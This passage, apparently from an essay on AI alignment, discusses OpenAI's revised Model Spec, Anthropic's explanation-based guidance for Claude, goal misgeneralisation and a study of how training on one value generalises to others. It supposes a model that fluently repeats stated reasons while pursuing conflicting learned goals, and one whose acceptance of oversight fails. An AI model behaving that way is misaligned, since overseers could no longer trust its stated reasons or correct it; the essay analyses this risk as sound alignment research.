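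OpenAI gave similar grounds for revising its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) says that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand human intentions and values well enough to exercise judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The new version organises the guidance around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. It also drops much of the detailed guidance on style, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI said its current models don't yet fully live up to the new version and that it is exploring training methods to change this.

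Both companies assume that a model can get from a stated reason to the right action in a case that nobody described. People already have much of what this requires before any particular lesson. A language model has to get it mostly from earlier training on human text. Askell and colleagues expect Claude to reason with human concepts by default because of the role of human text in its training. But a model could learn to repeat the reasons fluently without acting on them when they conflict with something else it has learned to pursue. Ordinary conversations would rarely reveal this.

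The choice of examples is therefore crucial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have answers that several considerations already support, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in hard cases. The complaint seems fair, because a model can't learn which of two interpretations of the Spec OpenAI means from examples on which both agree, just as an agent couldn't learn from the ordinary CoinRun levels whether its goal was to reach the coin or to go right.

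*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes experiments in which a model is trained to follow a single value from a set based on a constitution, then tested on values left out of that training. The results form a table G, where G(v₁, v₂) is how well training on v₁ carries over to v₂. The experiments cover four base models and two kinds of training, one on example answers and the other on pairs of answers in which one is preferred. The aim is to predict G before training. Comparing the tables for different base models is also a fairly direct test of the dispute, because if alignment depended only on the curriculum, training on one value should affect the others in the same way in every model.

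Anthropic supplements explanation with a few absolute prohibitions for the most dangerous cases. It also asks Claude to put human oversight ahead of its other ethical judgements, because training may have given it mistaken values without anyone noticing. But Claude learns to accept oversight through the same imperfect training, which could fail there too. People therefore also need ways to check and correct a model without relying on its cooperation.
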